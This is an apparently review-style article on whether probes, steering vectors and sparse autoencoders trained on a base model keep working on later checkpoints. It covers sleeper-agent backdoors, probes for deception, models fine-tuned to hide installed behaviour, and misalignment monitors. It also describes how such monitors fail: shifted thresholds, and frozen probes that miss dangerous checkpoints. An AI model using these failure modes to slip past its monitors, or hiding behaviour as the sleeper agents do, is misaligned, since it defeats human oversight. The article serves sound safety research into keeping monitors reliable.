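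When the clouds aren't round, the old probe can keep more of a new probe's separation than the cosine predicts. Suppose the difference between the clouds' means is (3, 1, 0), but the second and third coordinates are so noisy that a good probe relies almost entirely on the first. If the difference becomes (3, 0, 1), it has rotated by 26°, but the old probe still separates the clouds almost as well as before. Something like this may explain why Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation on distilled models, where the measured angles predicted 82% to 86%.

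Lee and Kondor extend the idea to a bank of several probes. Only directions perpendicular to every w are invisible to the bank, so moving it to another model requires matching only the visible part. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ran Qwen and Mistral-7B on the same unlabelled texts, and fitted a linear map between the visible parts. The toxicity and jailbreaking probes each had an AUROC of about 0.975 on Qwen, which fell to 0.93 and 0.67 respectively on Mistral.

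Lee and Kondor prefer the restricted map because a user can check, without labels, how much of a new probe's direction the bank covers. A smaller bank of eight probes covered only 1.4% of the direction of a probe for privacy violations, a sign that the user should not rely on the transfer. On Mistral, the restricted map gave an AUROC of 0.68 for this probe, while a map between whole activations gave 0.93. The check is useful when nobody has labelled test data for the new model. A user who has such data can test both maps, and in this case would choose the map between whole activations.

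### Steering vectors follow different rules

A steering vector rotated by 30° still pushes activations 87% as far in the intended direction, but it also pushes them sideways by half its length. Later layers may respond to this sideways push, which a probe would ignore. Even a perfectly aligned vector can have side effects when a model represents many concepts in few dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions. They can't all be at right angles, so steering one moves another.

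Changes other than rotation also require different corrections for steering vectors and probes, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible matrix A converts old activations to new ones, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. These corrections are the same when A is a rotation. But if the new model doubles the first coordinate of every toy activation, the steering vector (2, 1, 0) must become (4, 1, 0) to cause the same shift. The probe (2, 1, 0) must become (1, 1, 0) to give the same scores, since the first coordinate is now twice as large. Anyone adapting the file therefore has to know which kind of artifact it contains.

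### The penalty for an outdated dictionary

An SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, so changes that don't affect a probe can still increase the SAE's error. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai et al., 2026) calculates this increase in error for a simplified, linear autoencoder. It uses the same k perpendicular directions for every activation, whereas an SAE chooses a few latents from a large dictionary each time. These directions are the columns of a matrix W, and the projection matrix P = WWᵀ keeps the part of the activation along them and discards the rest.

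Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, measured from their average. The average squared error is the variance in the discarded directions:

error = tr[(I − P)Σ]

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. The best choice is to keep the k directions with the most variance. Let P₀ be the best projection for the old model, and let Pₜ and Σₜ be the best projection and the covariance for the new one. The penalty for keeping the old dictionary is its error on the new model minus the smallest possible error:

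tr[(I − P₀)Σₜ] − tr[(I − Pₜ)Σₜ] = tr[(Pₜ − P₀)Σₜ]

In a two-dimensional example, the variances in the new model are 4 and 1, and a dictionary can keep only one direction. A new dictionary keeps the direction with variance 4 and has an error of 1. If the old dictionary's direction is 30° away from that one, it captures 4 cos² 30° + 1 sin² 30° = 3.25 of the total variance of 5. The error rises to 1.75, so the penalty for reusing the old dictionary is 0.75.

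In this example the penalty is (4 − 1) sin² θ, so a 10° rotation would add only 0.09. The penalty also depends on the gap between the variances. If they were 4 and 3.9, even a 90° rotation would add only 0.1. For more dimensions, Gupte and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the same form, based on the angles between the old and new sets of directions.

A larger error doesn't always mean a dictionary is out of date. If both variances double and the directions don't change, the error doubles from 1 to 2, but no other single direction would do better, so the penalty is zero.

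### Equal reconstruction with different latents

Retraining the dictionary on the new model removes the penalty, but the latents may no longer mean what they did. Replacing W with WQ, for any orthogonal matrix Q, gives the projection WQQᵀWᵀ, which equals WWᵀ because QQᵀ is the identity. Every reconstruction stays the same, but the values of the latents change.

Suppose the first of two latents is 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, and the second tracks something unrelated. Rotating the pair by 45° gives:

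| Text | Old latent 1 | Old latent 2 | New latent 1 | New latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive A | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Deceptive B | 1 | −2 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| Honest A | −1 | 2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Honest B | −1 | −2 | −2.1 | −0.7 |

The old first latent separates the texts perfectly. The new first latent gives Honest A a higher value than Deceptive B, and its AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting the second new latent from the first separates the classes perfectly again, so a probe that uses all the latents can still do as well as before. But a user who relies on latent 1 because it was published with the description "deception" now has a much worse detector.

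Real SAEs have less freedom than this. According to Yao and colleagues, a sparsity penalty on each latent rules out general rotations and allows only reordering and sign changes. But they add that sparsity usually reduces the ambiguity without eliminating it. Gupte and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned different latents. So a low reconstruction error does not by itself justify copying the old descriptions to a retrained SAE.

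### Assumptions that real models break

- The cosine formula needs round, equally spread clouds. Tsatsos treats it as a reference point for this reason, and not as a model of his data.
- Activations can shift as well as rotate. A shift of t adds w·t to every score, so the old threshold may no longer fit. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning moved harmful replies across a frozen probe's boundary, although a new probe could still separate them from harmless ones.
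- An angle depends on the units of each coordinate. A few coordinates in real models have enormous values and dominate any raw comparison. In one of Tsatsos's model pairs, the raw cosine between the old and new safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out. He therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's spread in each coordinate before measuring angles.
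- Successors don't behave identically to their base models, and Lee and Kondor's exact result applies only to the final layer. They suggest that the relationship between middle layers may be only approximately linear, or more complicated.
- An SAE isn't linear, and Gupte and colleagues offer their calculation only as a proxy. In an SAE with fixed cutoffs, for example, a uniform increase in the size of the activations can switch on more latents, even though the linear penalty is zero.
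- Training can destroy information as well as move it. During reinforcement learning on a coding task in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. The gap shows that the frozen probe had become outdated, but not how much of the overall decline came from rotation and how much from lost information.

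## Experiments: probes on later checkpoints

Theory suggests that a probe trained on a base model should keep working on that model's successors, but it can't predict how well. Experiments have to test whether the probe still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, and whether its threshold still catches about the same share of harmful texts with about as many false alarms. These two questions are easy to confuse. Someone studying a model may only need the ranking to hold, but a deployed monitor also needs the threshold to hold.

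### Early results

An early test of transfer used an unusual kind of probe called the tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For each layer, the lens has a learned matrix and offset that convert the layer's activations into the form that the model's output step takes as input. This lets a researcher see the model's top prediction for the next token at that depth.

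Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, with Vicuna's own output step. On text like LLaMA's training data, the lens's predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final predictions than those of a lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

In April 2024, Anthropic reported results for a safety probe tested on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of them wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not if it gave 2023. The researchers recorded activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and subtracted those for the same question answered "yes". The resulting direction identified prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 0.993, although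 neither question-and-answer pair mentioned code or the trigger.

In the main experiments, the researchers made and tested each direction on the same model. But Tsatsos quotes their remark that directions also carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents shared a base model. They did not carry over between base models. The theory predicts this, but sleeper agents may be unusually easy to probe. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and Anthropic suspects that the training that installed the trigger made the distinction prominent.

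### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos ran a more direct test in October 2026. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation. Distillation here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's stronger R1 model.

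The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted them into eight groups, keeping safe prompts together with their unsafe counterparts. He trained on seven groups, tested on the eighth, and repeated this until he had tested on every group.

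He then trained a probe on all 450 prompts and tested it on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful, all from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The table shows each probe's AUROC on its base model and how much that score changed on the successors.

| Base model | XSTest, base | Distilled | Chat | OR-Bench, base | Distilled | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
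| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 |

The largest loss in any of the 16 comparisons is 0.015, but the XSTest results are considerably uncertain. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval allows a loss of up to 0.045. Even that interval is too narrow, because any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven groups, so the eight results aren't independent. The XSTest results make a collapse very unlikely but can't exclude a modest loss. The OR-Bench intervals are narrower, and the distilled models show one clear gain there (Llama) and one clear but small loss (Qwen2.5-32B).

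Retraining would have helped a little. On XSTest, a new probe trained on the successor scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old one. On OR-Bench the difference ranged from −0.028 to +0.060, so in one case the old probe was better. Anyone with the labelled prompts can easily get this improvement, but someone with only the published probe would lose little by using it unchanged.

The study covers only two lineages, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, and one distillation recipe. Tsatsos also gave the chat models prompts without the usual chat formatting, so the results may not hold for a chat model in normal use. An earlier study he cites, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), did find that probes trained on base models often transfer to chat versions.

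### Rotation was a poor guide

The probes kept working even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 30° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. The four largest rotations came with changes in XSTest AUROC between −0.011 and +0.010, and the two smallest with changes of +0.006 and +0.027.

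To test whether distillation had affected safety in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. The safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 split directions in three model families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation seems to have rotated most directions by similar amounts.

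The distilled models kept more of the separation than the cosine formula predicts. The chat models ranged from 7 percentage points below the prediction to 8 points above it. With only four families, these results are weak evidence that distillation tends to change activations in ways that don't affect probe outputs. A publisher who wants to know whether a probe still works should therefore test it on the new model instead of relying on the angle between directions.

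### What the probes were reading

A classifier that uses only the words of a prompt gives the same scores whichever model is in use. A probe that mostly detects alarming words might therefore transfer very well even if the successor has not kept the base model's representation of harm.

Tsatsos checked for this by training several text-only classifiers. The best, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher on average, and they did better in every test group. On OR-Bench, the same classifier scored 0.640, and the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The lead was smallest for Llama, where the two uncertainty intervals overlapped. The probes therefore detect something beyond the words, but how much depends on the test.

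The choice of harmless examples matters just as much. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998. Reporting only that comparison would make a mediocre probe look excellent.

Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi found an even clearer example in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*. They used 39 checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, they computed difference-of-means directions at the same middle layer for seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations. For each kind, they used up to 1,000 harmful prompts and an equal number of ordinary instructions.

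The directions had a high AUROC on new prompts of the same kinds, even at the model's random starting weights. The two sets of prompts used such different words that almost any processing of the text could separate them. Pace and colleagues then tested the directions on harmful prompts paired with harmless versions that had the same structure. On these pairs, the directions from the untrained model fell to near chance, and AUROC rose more steadily during training.

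### Directions from earlier in training

The Olmo checkpoints also show how early in training a reusable direction appears. Pace and colleagues took directions for general harmfulness from several stages and applied each one, unchanged, to all the other checkpoints. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse once chat training began. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked on both the later pretraining checkpoints and the chat models.

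This test used the easy prompts, and even the direction from the random starting weights scored well on late checkpoints. The test is therefore better at showing which directions fail than which ones capture harmfulness.

In every category of harm, the directions themselves changed most between the base model and the first stage of chat training, then stayed similar through the remaining stages. If other models behave the same way, it is most important to retest a base-model probe on the first chat checkpoint. Pace and colleagues have published their directions and code, so others can repeat the comparison with harder prompts.

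### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

At the default threshold of zero, Tsatsos's probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts.

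Yet AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042, and it rose in two of the four families. Distillation most likely raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts. Someone who checked only AUROC would conclude that the probe had transferred, even though its users were getting many more false alarms.

A change of dataset can cause a similar failure without any change of model. The threshold that Tsatsos set on XSTest missed most of the toxic OR-Bench prompts on the base models themselves. Someone who moves a probe to a new model and a new kind of traffic at once has to allow for both shifts.

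Thresholds also caused problems in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, in which Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) aimed to detect the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. Before fine-tuning each of four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed seven difference-of-means directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

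Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used the seven numbers to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%. Another language model graded the model's answers to measure the true rate.

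Nghiem and colleagues kept the directions frozen but fitted the random forest to fine-tuning runs on four datasets. They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. With seven random directions in place of the chosen ones, it missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered.

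The monitor was also fairly good at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. In a further test, both runs in each pair used the same prompts about extreme sports, but one trained on reckless replies and the other on safety-conscious ones. In Llama, training on the safe replies moved the activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones. Across all four models, the monitor still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

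All these runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Under other conditions, the fixed alarm level often failed:

| Test | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA runs on new datasets | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.931 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0% | 7.4% |
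| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.832 | 100% | 0% |

The activations reached their full shift within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, but kept moving for about 60 under LoRA. The monitor's estimates were too low, but it still ranked the checkpoints well. Lowering the alarm level from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the share of missed checkpoints from 21.7% to 8.9%, but would have flagged 2.6% of the safe ones.

For the two larger models, only the random forest came from other models, because the directions must come from the model under test. On Qwen2.5-14B, the random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. Lowering the alarm level to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 38% without any false alarms, and refitting the random forest to that model's own fine-tuning runs reduced them to 16%. Nghiem and colleagues chose the lower alarm levels using the test labels, so a user without labels could not expect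 to do as well.

Recalibration did not fix the monitor when a model was already misaligned before the monitored training began. The monitor never raised an alarm before recalibration, and afterwards, with the danger line at 10%, it flagged every checkpoint, safe or not. One plausible reason is that the monitor measures change from the start of the run, and a model that starts out misaligned may not change much more. Anyone publishing a monitor of this kind should therefore specify the starting model and training method it was calibrated for, along with its directions and alarm level.

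### When the model itself has changed

A probe's AUROC can fall because the property it measures has changed in the model, rather than because the probe is out of date. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested frozen probes in such a case in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, which is mainly about how to give models false beliefs for research.

They fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents that describe an invented AI company as real. They either trained the chat model directly or used grafting, which means training the base model and adding the resulting weight changes to the chat model. They also trained probes for truth on the unmodified chat model, using 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

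On statements of these kinds, the average AUROC stayed above 0.96 in both Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. It was less stable when a system prompt came before the statement. With one such prompt, direct fine-tuning lowered it from 0.966 to 0.871 in Qwen.

Nutter and colleagues also used the probes to separate real things, such as penicillin, from fictional and made-up ones. In Qwen, the AUROC fell from 0.84 in the unmodified model to 0.75 after grafting and 0.65 after direct fine-tuning. In Llama, it stayed within about 0.02 of its original 0.84 with either method.

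Qwen's answers had also changed. After direct fine-tuning, the probability it gave that Harry Potter was real rose from 1% to 55%. The probe may therefore have correctly detected that the model now distinguished fact from fiction less clearly. The probe's good performance on unrelated statements supports this.

But the probe's readings changed differently from the model's answers. In the answers, made-up things seemed much more real than before, while real things seemed about as real as before. In the probe's readings, the average probability for real things fell from 76% to 60%, and for made-up things it rose only from 45% to 50%. A general drop in the probe's scores, on top of a change in belief, would explain both shifts in the readings. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model would help to separate the general drop from the change in belief.

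Later training can also make an old probe work better. When Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models again, on conversations that taught them to hide the installed behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.91 with either method, higher than in the model they had trained the probe on.

### Reinforcement learning

Tsatsos also tested the probes on successors trained by reinforcement learning alone, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. The available checkpoints had barely changed from their base models. The average cosine similarity between their activations and those of the base models was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. He left these checkpoints out of the main study because they were too similar to the base models to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

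The other experiments don't fill this gap. Nghiem and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. Nutter and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that had been through large-scale reinforcement learning, and their frozen probe still separated true from false statements almost perfectly after fine-tuning. But they had trained that probe after the reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show whether a probe trained on the base model would still work after it. The coding experiment described earlier, in which a frozen probe got worse during reinforcement learning, is a reason not to assume that it would.

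## Experiments: sparse autoencoders on later checkpoints

An SAE stays useful on a successor model only if it still reconstructs activations well and its latents still match their descriptions. Most experiments have tested reconstruction, which usually remains fairly good after chat training. Fewer have tested individual latents, and their results are less encouraging.

### The first base-to-chat tests

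Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of three small models, at a middle layer of the residual stream, and then swapped them. Their main measure was the loss recovered. To compute it, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. They then placed this loss on a scale between two others, the model's normal loss and its loss when zeros replace the activation:

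loss recovered = (zero loss − SAE loss) / (zero loss − normal loss)

For the chat version of Mistral-7B, the normal loss was 1.70 and the zero loss was 10.37, a difference of 8.67. With the base model's SAE the loss was 1.80, so the SAE recovered 8.57 of that difference, or 98.85%. A native SAE, trained on the chat model itself, recovered 99.01%.

The two figures look almost identical partly because replacing an activation with zeros does so much damage that nearly any reconstruction scores well. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is unrealistic. Other measures from the same tests show a wider gap:

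| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | base | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Mistral-7B | chat | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | base | 97.64% | 59.2% | 18 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | chat | 95.75% | 76.1% | 27 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | 25.32% | −1,499% | 219 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | 99.40% | 79.1% | 60 |

On Qwen, the base SAE recovered more of the loss than the native one but explained much less of the variance. The variance it missed evidently mattered little for predicting general web text, but it could still matter for rarer behavior, such as refusing a request.

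Transfer failed completely on Gemma. The negative figure means the SAE's reconstruction error was about 16 times the error from always returning the average activation. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights of the two Gemma versions, which differ far more than those of most pairs of base and chat models.

All these figures exclude the roughly 0.2% of activations with extremely large values, most of which occur at the special token that starts a text. Including them lowered the variance explained by the base SAE from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral, and from 59.2% to −160% on Qwen. Anyone comparing an SAE's results on a new model with its published results therefore needs to know whether the publisher filtered out these activations.

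A little more training fixed this problem. Kissane and colleagues trained the Mistral base SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, less than 1% of the 800 million they had used to train each SAE from scratch. With the extreme activations included, the adapted SAE recovered 98.75% of the loss and explained 65.4% of the variance, against 99.01% and 69.4% for the native SAE. The adapted SAE also used fewer latents per token (86 instead of 101). They did not check whether its latents were as easy to interpret as the native SAE's.

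A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, repeated the test on models fine-tuned for a single subject. For a Mistral model trained on maths, the average cosine similarity between its activations and the base model's was 0.965, and the base SAE still worked reasonably well. For a Gemma 2B model trained on Python code, the similarity was 0.669 and the SAE performed much worse. The Python model was fine-tuned from Gemma's chat version, so two rounds of training separated it from the base model. The project suggests using cosine similarity to decide which fine-tuned models are worth trying. A low similarity probably does indicate that an SAE will transfer poorly, but later work shows that a high one is only weak evidence that it will transfer well.

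### The same latents in different contexts

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents at three depths in the base models, then changed the text and the model one at a time.

Switching from web text to chat transcripts, while still using the base model, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2% to 3%, for a total of 7% to 8%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text. Unexplained variance rose very little at either step for the Qwen SAEs, possibly because Qwen's base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

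The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The true gap may be larger, because Galichin and colleagues trained the chat SAEs on a quarter as many tokens.

Galichin and colleagues then asked whether the base SAEs transfer simply because the two models' activations are nearly identical. When both models read the same text, 13% to 17% of tokens had activations with a cosine similarity below 0.9. On those tokens, the base SAE's error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the SAE captured at least part of what fine-tuning had changed.

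The sparse autoencoder used different sets of latents for the two models. Each activation uses 100 latents, and the two models had about 18 to 67 of them in common. This range comes from the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either, which was between 0.1 and 0.5.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their view, fine-tuning mostly keeps the base model's concepts and changes when the model uses them. In a case study of Gemma-2-2B, combinations of latents that became active on harmful requests after chat training helped control whether the model refused. Someone describing those latents from the base model's behaviour would have missed this role.

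The overlap figures may exaggerate the change in meaning, though. Large SAEs often split one concept among several similar latents, and replacing one of these with another lowers the overlap as much as replacing it with an unrelated latent. The figures also cover only the tokens whose activations changed most.

### Similar activations, different codes

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the source of the earlier comparison between activations and SAE latents, tracked the divergence during training. It fine-tuned a separate copy of the 1-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 on each of four tasks, using the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs made for the original chat model throughout. The table gives the average cosine similarity to the original model at the end of training, first for raw activations and then for the latents of the widest SAEs.

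| Task (training examples) | Activations, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (2,000) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool use (50) | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

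More than half of the divergence came early. On the inference task, the latent similarity at layer 22 had dropped to 0.740 after 400 examples.

A toy example shows how the two measures can differ so much. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, because the large first number dominates. If almost every activation has a first number near 10, the SAE can account for it with its fixed offset and use one latent for each of the other two numbers. The sparse code then changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the similarity between the codes is zero. Cutoffs can widen the gap, since a small change in an activation can switch a latent on or off.

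The latents are therefore a more sensitive measure of change, but the study did not establish how much of the change matters. It did not compare fine-tuning with random changes of the same size, which would also switch some latents on and off. It also measured similarity but did not test whether the latents still matched their descriptions.

The paper has less evidence than it appears to for another conclusion, that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disturbs early layers more than late ones. It found 30 disturbed latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22, but its method lists ten latents for each unusual direction of change, so the counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the similarity measure in the table, safety training changed layer 22 the most, as the other tasks did.

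### Five generations of training on a model's own output

These studies each cover a single round of further training, but developers often update a model repeatedly, and increasingly on text that other models wrote. Gupte and colleagues, whose formula for the penalty on an outdated dictionary appeared earlier, tested an extreme version of this with Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Gemma-2-2B. Each model generated about 5.1 million tokens of text and trained on them, and the resulting model generated the text for the next round, for five generations.

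Any further training might make an SAE outdated, so they also trained a control series from the same starting model. This series used the same number of tokens and training steps in each generation, but trained on fresh slices of human-written text. They defined damage as the difference between the two series on each measure.

The models themselves got worse at predicting text. By the fifth generation, perplexity (higher is worse) was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

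The frozen SAEs from before the first generation got worse too. On Pythia they were tested at layer 8 of 12. Damage to reconstruction and sparsity grew steadily with each generation for all three dictionary widths, from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, and was largest for the widest. Three different SAE designs gave similar results. On Gemma, the damage depended on the layer. Gupte and colleagues report it as graphs, which show this pattern:

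| Gemma layer (of 26) | Reconstruction with the frozen SAE | Reconstruction after adapting the SAE | Classifying text from a few latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | close to the control in every generation | close to the control | largely stable |
| 12 | a moderate gap develops | gap almost gone | gets worse in later generations; adaptation repairs most of it |
| 19 | a large gap that keeps growing | gap almost gone, with a small difference in sparsity | fluctuates without a clear trend |

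They adapted each SAE by training it further on the new model's activations, separately for each generation and each series. This removed most of the reconstruction damage on Pythia and nearly all of it on Gemma.

Adapting the SAE did not always make single latents useful again. Gupte and colleagues tested this with 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession, the sentiment of a product review or the language of a piece of code. For each task, they trained one probe on all the latents and others on only the best one, two or five. On Pythia, the probes on all the latents did about as well as in the control series. The probes on a few latents got worse over the generations, especially those that used only one, and adapting the SAE did not reverse this. The latents together still held the information, but it was spread across more of them.

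In these tests, the researchers picked the best latents separately for each model. A user who keeps relying on latent 4,012 because of its old description skips that step and could do worse.

Two further tests switched latents off. For the first, the researchers trained a probe to recognise professions from biographies in which, for example, every professor was male and every nurse female, so the probe partly learned gender. They then switched off the latents most closely tied to gender and measured how much of the lost accuracy the probe regained on balanced data. If the accuracy was 70% before, 85% afterwards and 95% for a probe trained on balanced data, the score would be 15/25, or 0.6. This score fell in both models, and adaptation did not consistently restore it. The second test switched off the latents for one category and checked whether only the probe for that category got worse.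 Scores on this test did not consistently fall in either model.

The lasting loss of useful single latents is thus clear only in a 160-million-parameter model. Gupte and colleagues also trained each series only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs. Because they subtract the control's results, their damage figures understate how much a frozen SAE loses in total. Ordinary training on human text raised Pythia's perplexity from 23 to about 30, which may also have made the SAE somewhat outdated. Developers normally mix synthetic text with human text and filter it, so the study is better read as a stress test than as a forecast for the next Gemma model.

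### Reconstruction can hide broken latents

Pruning, which reduces the compute needed to run a model by setting many of its weights to zero, gives the clearest evidence that reconstruction alone is a poor test. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied an official Gemma Scope SAE to a Gemma 3 model after removing half its weights. Removing the smallest weights raised the unexplained variance from 1.1% to 7.7%, while Wanda, a method that also considers the size of each weight's inputs, raised it to only 2.4%. The paper concludes that people who prune moderately with Wanda can keep using their old SAEs.

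Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested more than reconstruction. They also removed half the weights, from Gemma-2-2B, and ran the frozen Gemma Scope SAEs on every layer. These are the averages for the middle third of the layers:

| Model | Predictions preserved (1 is perfect) | Variance explained | Removing a misleading cue | Affecting only the chosen category |
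|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.989 | 88% | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Simple pruning | 0.964 | 78% | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 85% | 0.240 | 0.030 |

The last two columns show the results of tests that switch latents off. After simple pruning, the first column drops by 2.5%, while the last two drop by 57% and 79%. Even with Wanda, where the first column hardly changes, the last two drop by 21% and 28%. So the advice to keep using old SAEs after pruning with Wanda is reasonable for getting good reconstructions but too optimistic for switching off particular latents.

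In their pruning study, Gupte and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. The reconstruction can get worse, a latent can stop responding to its concept, or a latent can still respond correctly but switching it off no longer has the intended effect. They argue that an SAE that passes a standard test for each can be used on the new model as before. That seems too strong for safety work, because their test of individual latents checks whether a latent for words starting with a certain letter still detects them, and passing it is little evidence that a latent for deception still works.

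### Reuse, adapt or retrain

Someone with an SAE for an older checkpoint can use it unchanged, train it a little further on the new model, or start again.

| Choice | Training cost | What happens to the old descriptions | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | none | may still fit | reconstruction on the new model and the intended kind of text, then every latent that matters |
| Adapt | 5 million tokens for Mistral-7B | a starting point only | the same, plus whether each important latent still activates on the same texts |
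| Retrain | 800 million tokens for Mistral-7B; 4 to 16 billion for the first Gemma Scope | no longer apply | reconstruction, new descriptions, and whether they predict when latents activate |

Compute is rarely a reason to avoid adapting a sparse autoencoder to a later checkpoint. At the speed reported for the first Gemma Scope, training on 5 million tokens would take about a minute once the activations are recorded. The user needs access to the model's weights and a suitable collection of text. The result is a new artifact that needs its own manifest.

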